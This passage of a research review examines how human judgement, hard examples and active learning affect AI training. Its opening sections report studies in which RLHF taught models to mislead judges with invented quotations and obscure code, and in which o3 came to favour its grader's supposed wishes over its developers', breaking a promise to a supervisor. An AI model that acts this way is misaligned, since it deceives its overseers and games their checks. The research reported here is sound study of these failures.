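All of these studies of over-optimization treat the judge as always right. But human judges make mistakes on hard tasks, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes too.

Wen and colleagues tested this objection in the experiment in which RLHF raised human approval but barely changed correctness. On the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Its 35 judges were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. On the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs and could run tests on them. Judges earned more when they were right.

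The error rates in the table cover all outputs. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
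| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After the training in the first row, the judges were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes allowed for each answer both before and after RLHF, and the judges of the programs spent slightly longer afterwards, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

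The trained model was better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, it sometimes started arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which exposed the error. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs also became harder to read, so judges had to rely on a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test its judge wrote and was approved, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the full set. The model's program for the same problem before RLHF had passed 58.3 percent, but its code was clear enough that people could easily find the fault.

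A company that measured progress by asking these judges would have reported a clear improvement. Its developers might have missed the problem too, because they would have been reading the same persuasive answers. But the experiment tested only 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks, so it is weak evidence about how often training on human approval fails to add capability.

### How far better judging helps

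Wen and colleagues also tested whether the human judgements were at fault rather than the training method. They repeated the training, but rewarded the model only if its answer was actually correct or its program passed all the tests. This time correctness improved, human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and judges were fooled much less often. So the same model could learn the tasks with the same kind of training, and had failed to before because the reward was poor.

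This better reward also came from people. Three to five readers settled the correct answer to each question, and people wrote an average of 34 tests per programming problem, in both cases without a time limit. Careful human judgement therefore did make the model more capable, but people applied it to the tasks rather than to the model's outputs. They did this work once, before the model had produced anything, and their answers and tests could then score any number of attempts.

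Giving people more time to judge the outputs themselves was less successful. The reward in the first row of the table came from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and the judges' error rate rose most after training on this reward. The errors could have come from the persuasive arguments those people had seen or from the reward model's imitation of their verdicts. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

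Having people judge an answer in smaller pieces looks more promising. In the maths example from Davidson and colleagues, having people mark every step of a solution, rather than checking only the final answer, improved performance about as much as an eightfold increase in compute. This is good evidence that detailed judgement adds something an answer key lacks, although a mathematical step is easier to check than most expert work. Tools that help judges find errors may extend this benefit to other fields.

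The reply is weakest on tasks where a developer most needs people to compare outputs. If a program or a group of patient readers can establish the right answer, the developer can train on that answer and has little need for comparisons. A legal strategy or a research plan may have no right answer that can be established this way, and someone's impression of the output may be the best reward available.

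Even an accurate check doesn't determine what the model learns to aim for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. They wanted to know whether the model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. These normally coincide, so nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it is aiming for.

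To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from early in the run, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy 24 percent. With a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

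The same trend appeared, on average, in harmless coding style choices across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote code in the style it believed the grader liked, even when it believed users or developers preferred another. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

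This finding concerns automated graders, not human comparisons, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure whether the model's capability suffered. It matters for the reply because it shows that replacing human judges with automatic ones does not stop a model from optimizing for its grader's approval. Such a model will do good work as long as the grader is right, but its test scores are a poor guide to how well it will do on tasks where the grader misses errors or where there is no grader.

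Flawed checks may strengthen a model's tendency to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. A carelessly written test could therefore do more damage than one bad training example, because the model may learn to please the grader even on tasks with sound tests.

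## When hard examples teach more than easy ones

According to Premise 2, judgements on hard cases teach a model more than judgements on other cases. A model has little to learn from problems it already solves, but it may also learn nothing from problems far beyond its ability. Researchers who have tested the premise have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they use "hard" to mean different things.

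### Four measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of difficulty is the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that succeed. It requires a grader that can tell success from failure.

For comparisons, researchers can use validation loss instead. They train a model on some of the comparisons and calculate its loss on each of the rest. A high loss means the model predicted the opposite choice based on the comparisons it was trained on.

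A comparison can also be hard because the two outputs are almost equally good. Researchers usually measure this quality gap as the difference between two ratings. Finally, a task can be hard for human experts, who may take a long time over it or often get it wrong.

These measures can give different results for a single case. Suppose a model has to summarise a report in exactly 25 words and succeeds in one attempt out of 50. A person then compares two of its summaries, one with 25 words and a fuller one with 31, and picks the one with 25.

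| Measure | What happens in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 2 percent of attempts succeed | Hard |
| Validation loss | Most other comparisons favour fuller answers, so a model trained on them predicts the wrong choice | Hard |
| Quality gap | One summary follows the instruction and the other breaks it | Easy |
| Difficulty for experts | Anybody can count to 25 | Easy |

This comparison would be worth buying because a person can judge it in seconds and the model still has a lot to learn about the task. A developer who looked only for tasks that experts find hard would miss it.

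### Why identical results teach nothing

Most of the experiments on pass rates use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts, often eight, at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

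Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model can't learn anything from the scores.

Let p be the pass rate and G the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

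1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |

At a pass rate of 2 percent, a developer who makes eight attempts per task wastes about 85 percent of the groups, because all eight attempts fail. Making 64 attempts per task avoids most of this waste but takes eight times as much computation.

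Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the total weight on the correct attempts as proportional to √(k(m − k)), where k of the m attempts are correct. With four correct attempts out of eight, the total is 4, or 1 for each correct attempt. With one correct attempt out of eight, that attempt gets 2.65. A rare success therefore changes the model a lot, which helps if the attempt was sound and does harm if it succeeded by luck.

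Easy problems can still take up much of the training if there are enough of them. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a standard set of school maths problems, ordinary GRPO spent 36.4 percent of its gradient budget (roughly, its adjustments to the weights) on problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time.

### The hardest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which problems a developer should choose if they can afford only a tenth of those available. They used GSM8K, which has 7,473 maths problems for training, and a set of puzzles in which the model tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. Each model first attempted every maths problem five times and every puzzle ten times. The researchers then used GRPO to train separate copies of each model on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth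 near the median and a random tenth. Every copy got 1,000 training steps, each with eight attempts at one problem.

The table gives the rise in test score in percentage points, followed in brackets by the percentage of training steps in which the group was mixed.

| Problems and model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7) | 26.7 (24.5) | 29.5 (19.0) | 34.2 (34.1) |
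| School maths, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8) | 24.3 (18.9) | 34.9 (18.4) | 39.4 (29.5) |
| School maths, Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6) | 28.5 (23.3) | 36.2 (21.5) | 37.3 (40.2) |
| School maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9) | 39.4 (42.0) | 39.4 (39.3) | 40.3 (55.2) |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 (9.0) | −3.2 (5.7) | −1.6 (11.5) | 13.6 (14.4) |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 (2.3) | 10.1 (7.2) | 12.5 (8.0) | 22.4 (13.5) |
| Puzzles, Phi-4 | 29.6 (14.2) | 28.8 (15.3) | 28.8 (19.3) | 32.8 (19.1) |

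The hardest tenth of the problems gave the largest gain every time. A problem is most likely to produce a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, when its pass rate is 50 percent. But the researchers chose the problems only once, at the start, and pass rates rose as the model improved. As a problem's pass rate climbs from 50 to 95 percent, its chance of a mixed group falls from 99 to 34 percent, while a harder problem that climbs from 10 to 50 percent sees its chance rise from 57 to 99 percent. Across all the runs, the share of mixed steps accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the gains.

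Training on the hardest tenth of problems worked far better than training on the easiest tenth, but few developers would choose the easiest tenth on purpose, so random choice is the fairer baseline. The hardest tenth beat random choice by only 1 to 5 points on school maths, and by 4 to 15 points on the puzzles. But a tenth of the 125 training puzzles is just 12, too few to teach a model much. Even the easiest 12 raised Phi-4's score by almost 30 points, so the training was probably eliciting an ability that the model already had.

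A second test gives the premise better support. Pikus and colleagues trained models only on school maths problems with a pass rate below 25 percent. These models scored 14 to 16 points higher than models trained on an equal number of the other problems, and 1 to 7 points higher than models trained for the same number of steps on the full set of 1,000 problems. Including the easier problems therefore wasted some of the training.

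There is little evidence that the benefit extends to harder kinds of problem. The researchers gave versions of Qwen3-4B 15 questions from a much harder competition, with eight attempts at each. The original model solved five at least once, and the version trained on the hardest tenth of school maths problems solved six. The researchers present this as superior generalization, but one extra question could easily be luck. The abstract also reports gains of up to 47 percent from hard examples, although the largest gain in the main results is 39.4 points.

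No person chose these problems. The experiment measured difficulty by the models' own attempts, and the datasets already contained the answers. The experiment therefore supports training on problems with a low pass rate, but doesn't test whether experts can find or write such problems. It also held the number of problems constant, but not their cost. If a hard problem takes an expert several times as long to write and check, an advantage of 1 to 5 points over random choice may not be worth the money.

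*Structure Over Scale* (2026) stretches the result by citing it as a reason to train on maths problems with a difficulty rating of at least 8.5 out of 10, a measure that Pikus and colleagues never tested. The paper selects its second set of hard problems using the pass rate of one 32-billion-parameter model, but problems that are hard for that model may not be hard for the model a developer wants to train.

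### How hard is too hard

Practitioners also favour hard tasks, but within limits. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the pass rate reaches about 70 percent, a developer might retire the task for harder ones. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, because those at 0 may become learnable after some training on the others.

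The lower limit makes sense if the developer runs many attempts per task, since 64 attempts at a 2 percent pass rate usually include both passes and failures. The upper limit must have another explanation, because at 70 percent even eight attempts nearly always include both. Presumably the model has less to gain from a task it passes that often and will soon solve it reliably anyway.

If the current model never passes a task, the task may be too hard for it or may be impossible, perhaps because the builder left out necessary information. To find out which, one founder had another person try the task blind. If that person succeeds, the developer knows the task is feasible and can keep it for later.

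Some experiments with small models suggest leaving very hard problems out of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorts maths problems by how many of a model's eight attempts succeed. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave the largest gains, and training on problems the model never solved gave the smallest. A mixture of easy and medium problems worked better than the full dataset.

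The researchers then trained models on one problem at a time. Some hard problems helped, but many made the model worse, sometimes below its level before training. In one case, the model earned its reward by answering a geometry question with just the correct number, 40, and no reasoning. GRPO gives a large weight to a correct answer when the model's other attempts at the problem fail, so rewarding an answer like this can teach the model to skip the reasoning on other problems too.

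This seems to contradict Pikus and colleagues, but their hardest tenth of problems was probably less hard. On school maths, 30 to 55 percent of the training steps on that tenth produced mixed groups, so the models must have solved many of the problems some of the time.

The best level of difficulty also changes as the model learns. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked 1,495 school maths problems while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained. Only 21 percent of the problems that began with a pass rate between 37.5 and 62.5 percent were still in that range at the end.

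They then reselected problems throughout training based on the model's current pass rate. Staying in that medium range gave a test score of 64.5 percent, about the same as the 64.4 percent from training on everything. Working up to problems with pass rates between 25 and 50 percent raised the score to 65.9 percent. Going on to problems with pass rates between 12.5 and 37.5 percent lowered it to 64.1 percent. These differences are small and come from one small model on one set of problems, but all three repeats showed the same pattern.

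Selecting problems this precisely requires accurate pass rates, which take many attempts to measure. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) labelled a problem difficult if the model solved it at most 10 percent of the time. They estimate that if someone labelled the same problems twice, with 8 to 16 attempts per problem each time, only 63 to 73 percent of the problems labelled difficult at least once would get the label both times. Raising that to 90 percent would take about 242 attempts per problem.

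Such errors can make a hard problem look hopeless. Chakma and colleagues re-examined 218 problems that an earlier rule excluded because the model had earned no reward on them during training. Given 128 more attempts at each, the model solved 116 of them at least once. Training also improved performance on another group of problems, which earlier researchers had called unlearnable, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Still, poor labels may do little damage to training, since two selection rules that removed very different amounts of useful data produced models that scored within one point of each other.

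All of these studies measure difficulty by the model's own attempts. Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, instead used the difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5. They trained three small models with GRPO, either on all levels or only on levels 1 to 3. Leaving out the harder levels raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score from 18.7 to 21.5 percent and the 1.5-billion model's from 36.6 to 38.4 percent. It made almost no difference to the 3-billion model (47.0 against 46.9 percent). The 1.5-billion model did better even on level 5 problems when it trained only on levels 1 to 3, so easy data can sometimes prepare a model for hard tasks. Yadav and colleagues expect the opposite result for models with more than 70 billion parameters, but did not test any.

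Developers can also adapt problems that are too hard or too easy:

- *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes problems that a model fails in all of 64 attempts and rewrites them in easier formats. What the model learns from these carries over to the original problems.
- *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) combines the model's own reasoning with expert solutions and trains the model on the result before reinforcement learning begins.
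- *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) makes nearly solved problems harder by starting the model partway through a failed attempt.

Expert solutions matter most for human feedback, because they let people help with problems that the model never solves.

### Difficult comparisons

Experiments on comparisons suggest the opposite. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by validation loss. They split a set of comparisons in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They repeated this three times and ranked the comparisons by average loss. In a related test, different models learned to predict held-out comparisons in much the same order, so difficulty seems to depend on the comparisons themselves and not just on the training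 run.

They then trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of comparisons. Including the difficult comparisons lowered the results for all four. The clearest figures are for models trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons based on ratings by AI models, and tested on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's. Ordinary DPO on all the data gave a Mistral model a win rate of 12.5 percent and a Llama model 15.5 percent. Training on only the easier half, presented from easy to difficult, raised these to 28.9 and 25.3 percent. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 9 to 16 percent, meaning percentage points.

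Gao, Li and colleagues tested whether the difficult comparisons were mislabelled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the most difficult 40 percent. This did not help, and they concluded that labelling errors were not the main cause. But the test can only detect labels that are mostly reversed. If the labels on close comparisons are random, they will still be random after the swap.

Their experiment on model size is better evidence that models can learn from difficult comparisons. They added comparisons in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, and found where the results peaked. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64 percent of the data, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81 percent. If the difficult comparisons were pure noise, a larger model should not benefit from them more than a smaller one.

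No person judged any of these results. A reward model scored the answers in the experiments on swapped labels and model size. The researchers also acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer answers, which AI judges often score higher. When they corrected for length, the Llama model's gain shrank from 9.8 points to 6.7.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable independent test of the same selection method, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A Llama model trained with the method had a higher plain win rate than one trained with ordinary DPO (30.4 versus 16.8 percent), but its win rate corrected for length was slightly lower (8.9 versus 9.4 percent). For a Mistral model, the corrected rate was also lower (3.9 versus 5.1 percent). Much of the benefit of dropping difficult comparisons may therefore come from longer answers.

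In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at difficult prompts instead of difficult comparisons. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, they took ten answers from the model they wanted to train, averaged the scores a reward model gave them, and counted the prompt as difficult if the average was low. This measure is questionable because a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o rate 800 of the prompts, and its ratings matched their four difficulty levels more than 85 percent of the time.

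Each DPO training pair consisted of the best and worst of five answers to a prompt. Training on the hardest quarter of the prompts raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama-based model called Tulu from 18.1 to 24.2 percent, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5 percent. Hard prompts therefore helped, but less than easier ones. Training on the easiest 30 percent of prompts gave the best result, 38.9 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for the full set. On a second test, the advantage over the full set was only 1.3 points.

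The model's answers to hard prompts may have been too poor to learn from. To get better answers, Xiao and colleagues tried choosing the best of 20, or taking the preferred answer from a much larger model, but neither method improved on the full set. The difference between hard and easy prompts nearly disappeared with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached 34.3 percent with hard prompts and 34.8 percent with easier ones. Llama has about as many parameters as Tulu, so the difference depends on how capable the model already is, not only on its size.

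Close comparisons, in which the two answers have similar ratings, are also common. In UltraFeedback, about half of the pairs differ by less than one rating point. Pang and colleagues trained a model with DPO on 5,000 comparisons at each of three gap sizes and found that larger gaps gave better results. They point to a known weakness of DPO, which is that it only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two are nearly identical, training can make both less likely.

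They therefore used DPO for the clear comparisons only. For the 7,387 closest pairs, they ignored the rejected answer and fine-tuned the model to imitate the preferred one. This raised the Llama model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4 percent with ordinary DPO to 14.4 percent. An answer can be worth imitating even if it is hardly better than the rejected one. However, the model's win rate on another test, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent. The method was also sensitive to the definition of "close". When the researchers counted about half of all pairs as close, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 3.8 percent, well below ordinary DPO.

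### Why the findings differ

The type of reward partly explains this. A hard maths problem has as definite an answer as an easy one, so an automatic check can be just as reliable for both. With GRPO, the model also learns little from tasks it can't yet do, because when every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same reward and their advantages are zero.

DPO has no such filter. It weights each comparison's gradient by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model currently gives to the recorded choice. Every comparison starts at P = 0.5. Once training has raised an easy one to 0.9, its weight has fallen to 0.1. If a difficult one has meanwhile slipped to 0.2, its weight has grown to 0.8, eight times as large. The comparisons the model fails to learn therefore end up with the most influence, whether or not they contain anything useful.

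That makes the reliability of the labels crucial, but the experiments tested AI feedback on difficult cases, not human feedback. The comparisons in UltraFeedback come from AI ratings, and Xiao and colleagues used a reward model to choose the better answer. An expert with enough time might judge close or surprising comparisons much more reliably, which might make the difficult comparisons the most valuable ones. Researchers could test this by having experts relabel the comparisons with the highest validation loss and then training on them again.

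The reason a comparison is difficult also matters. If two answers are about equally good, even a perfect judge's label adds little information. But validation loss is also high when a reward model scores a convincing wrong answer above a right one, even though the quality gap is large and an expert can label the pair reliably. The 25-word summary is a mild example of this second kind. Ranking comparisons by validation loss groups both kinds together, and Gao, Li and colleagues discarded both.

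Premise 2 is therefore too broad. The evidence supports it fairly well for tasks with a reliable grader and a low but nonzero pass rate. For comparisons, difficulty alone is a poor reason to pay more, at least until someone has checked that expert judges can agree on the answer.

The premise that hard examples teach more may hold better for frontier models, because more capable models handled difficult data better in several of these experiments. But this is an extrapolation, since none of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. Hard tasks also become easier as models improve, so a developer who wants to keep training on hard tasks has to keep finding new ones.

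## How people and models find and label hard cases together

A developer can keep up a supply of hard cases by running a loop:

1. Find cases that the current model, or its reward model, gets wrong.
2. Collect more cases like them.
3. Have people or models judge the new cases.
4. Retrain on the judgements, then look for the new model's errors.

Retraining is automatic, but projects divide the rest of the work between people and models in different ways. The division affects how much an expert can do in an hour. An expert may invent only one or two problems that the model gets wrong in that time, but can judge many more cases if a program picks them.

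In active learning, researchers choose which examples to label by how much they expect a model to learn from the labels. When Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 on clips of robots and games, it sometimes did worse than choosing clips at random.

### Convincing wrong solutions

Davidson and colleagues' estimate of an eightfold gain from marking each step of a maths solution comes from an early, large run of this loop. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model based on GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems. Paid labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid step that was a poor idea. A reward model trained on these marks estimated the probability that each step was right, then multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution.

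The labellers' time was scarce, and reviewing solutions with obvious mistakes would have wasted it. So a program checked each final answer against the answer key, and the reward model ranked the solutions with wrong answers. The labellers saw the top-ranked ones, which the researchers call convincing wrong-answer solutions. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of them, and the labellers' job was to find the first mistake.

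The researchers ran ten rounds of this selection and retrained the reward model between rounds. Only 13 percent of the solutions labelled in these rounds ended in the right answer, compared with 85 percent in a short earlier phase without the selection. Even so, 74 percent of the steps were correct, so the labellers still spent much of their time confirming correct steps.

Lightman and colleagues would have had to pay for a second dataset of randomly chosen solutions to test whether the selection helped, so they ran a simulation instead. Their largest reward model took the place of the human labellers and labelled solutions for training smaller reward models. A small model first ranked 1,000 solutions to each problem. In the active learning version, 80 percent of the chosen solutions were the most convincing wrong ones, and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. The researchers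 estimate from the slopes of the two trend lines that active learning was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random choice, which means a developer would need roughly 38 labelled solutions instead of 100.

That figure is based on the number of labels, not the time people spend on them. A person may take longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, or may miss it, and the simulation doesn't account for either possibility. The figure also covers only a single round of selection. When the researchers retrained the selecting model between simulated rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They retrained the model throughout the real data collection but did not test whether that helped.

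The benefit of training a reward model on human-marked steps carried over to new material. On more than 200 questions from recent physics, chemistry and maths exams, this model picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for one trained on final answers. The researchers did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the gain came only from choosing better among them.

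### People who try to fool a model

Labellers in the maths project judged errors that a program had found. In adversarial data collection, people look for the errors themselves.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowd workers received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. One passage described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labeled the statement definitely correct.

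Workers saw the model's prediction after each try and could try again, up to ten times in the later rounds. Other workers then checked the statements that had fooled the model, since a model may seem wrong only because the statement doesn't fit the label. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data collected.

| Round | Confirmed model errors, as a share of statements | Average tries per passage | Median seconds per confirmed error |
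|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 125 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 189 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages | 6.9% | 7.4 | 190 |

Hard cases took more effort to find as the model improved. It improved partly because of the new data and partly because the researchers switched to a stronger type of model after the first round.

Training on the collected statements raised one model's accuracy on the adversarial tests from 32.8 to 53.7 percent. Its accuracy on two ordinary tests of the same task hardly changed (92.7 to 92.6 percent, and 90.6 to 91.0 percent). The model got better at handling the kind of statement people write to fool models, but it is less clear that its understanding of text improved.

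In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions that would fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All the groups used the same Wikipedia passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

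On three earlier adversarial tests, a model trained on questions that had fooled BERT beat one trained on ordinary questions by 6 to 10 points. On 12 other datasets, training on the questions that had fooled BERT usually gave worse results. BERT did significantly better on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions. On a set of biomedical questions, it found the exact answer 35.1 percent of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5 percent after training on questions that had fooled it.

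Questions that fooled the model usually made worse training data than a random sample of the same workers' attempts. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that workers, who earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model, stopped asking about things it did well. In samples of equal size, 368 ordinary questions began with "when" or "who", compared with 209 of those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on its own errors gets fewer examples of everything else. Mixing the adversarial questions with an existing set of ordinary ones reduced the disadvantage.

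One round of collection may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds, using only ten paragraphs as source material to make that many rounds feasible. One group of workers wrote statements with no model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Researchers wrote about 1,000 test statements on the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model.

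For the first four rounds, the ordinary data gave the best results. After that, the gains from ordinary data levelled off while those from adversarial data kept growing. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group reached 84.4 percent accuracy and made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run.

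But when the researchers used the same data to train a newer model, which no worker had tried to fool, the reduction in errors shrank to about 16 percent. On tests with other passages, there was no advantage. A developer who pays people to look for a model's errors in contract law should therefore expect the model to improve at contract law, at least at first, but not to become more capable in general. These models were small by current standards, and larger ones may generalise more widely from such data. If they don't, the extent to which human judgement speeds up frontier progress will depend on how quickly developers can repeat this work in each new field.

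### When the model picks the cases

In the usual form of active learning, a model searches a pool of unlabelled examples for the ones it is least sure about, and people label them. This saves people the effort of searching. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight such methods on questions about photographs, with five models and four datasets, using existing labels in place of human labellers. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes worse.

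The methods had used their budget on questions that the models could not learn to answer. For 25 to 30 percent of the examples, the models assigned the right answer a low probability throughout training. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing what a symbol on a car stands for. Others required several steps of reasoning, and others were ambiguous, such as asking what is on the shelf when there are several things on it. A model's uncertainty about such questions stays high however many of them it trains on, so the methods kept selecting more of them.

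When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, consisting mainly of these outliers, active learning became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing less of the pool gave a smaller improvement. The researchers offer the method as a diagnosis, and a developer trying to save on labels can't copy it, because they identified the outliers by training a model on the whole labelled pool.

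Outliers need different remedies. Questions that require reading text may become learnable when a developer switches to a model that can read. An ambiguous question will still be ambiguous even with a better model, so somebody has to rewrite it or decide that several answers are acceptable. The model's uncertainty looks much the same in both cases, so it makes sense for a person to look through a sample of the chosen cases before the developer pays for thousands of labels.

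Google's advertising business reports better results from a loop in which experts label the confusing cases. Krause and Chang (2025) describe the loop in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large set of ads as, say, clickbait or harmless. A program then groups similar ads, looks for places where the two labels overlap, and sends experts pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels. Some of the experts' labels go into retraining the model, and the rest into measuring how well it agrees with the experts. The loop stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or when it no longer improves.

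The table shows agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, more complex task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, simpler task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, more complex task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

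A few hundred expert labels matched or beat 100,000 crowd labels, although only the larger model improved. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which cases to label, because the experts were also more reliable than the crowd. On the more complex task, the experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78, while the crowd agreed with them at only 0.41. The share of bad ads in the data also rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. A few hundred randomly chosen ads with expert labels would have been a better baseline. Krause and Chang say the method reliably beats crowd labels only if the experts' kappa is above 0.8, so for hard cases the quality of the labelers may matter as much as the selection of cases.

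### Problems that current models fail

Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians now do a version of what the crowd workers did in 2019. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a 2026 article from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, describes experts recruited by the company Mercor for AI labs. They write clinical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough to make a model answer wrongly, and then correct the answer.

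Such problems can quickly stop being hard for models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for the data company Surge AI. According to Dagens PS, he constructs problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour. One mathematician's experience can't show how quickly this usually happens, but it suggests that experts are poor judges of which problems will be hard for a model, so they have to try each problem on the model itself.

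Problems that a model solves only occasionally are often better for training than problems it never solves. A developer who buys only problems that the model fails on every attempt will therefore reject some of the best training material and buy some that is still too hard for the model to learn from.

The expert's contribution also varies. In an interview published by Surge AI, Grechuk describes a problem that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, got wrong. The models he tried wrote code to search for an answer by brute force instead of reasoning about the structure of the problem. When he gave GPT-5 the steps of the correct method, it worked through them and reached the right answer. It could carry out the method but had not chosen it, so training on the corrected solution might elicit an existing ability more than teach a new one. Surge AI sells this kind of expert work, so it has a commercial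 interest in examples where a little guidance makes the difference.

### Retrieving cases like the known errors

Writing every hard case by hand limits how many a developer can collect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a small number of human judgements to guide the selection and labelling of millions of existing comparisons. They wanted to build better open reward models and suspected that the data was holding the field back. Of the 20 highest-scoring open reward models on a popular benchmark, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

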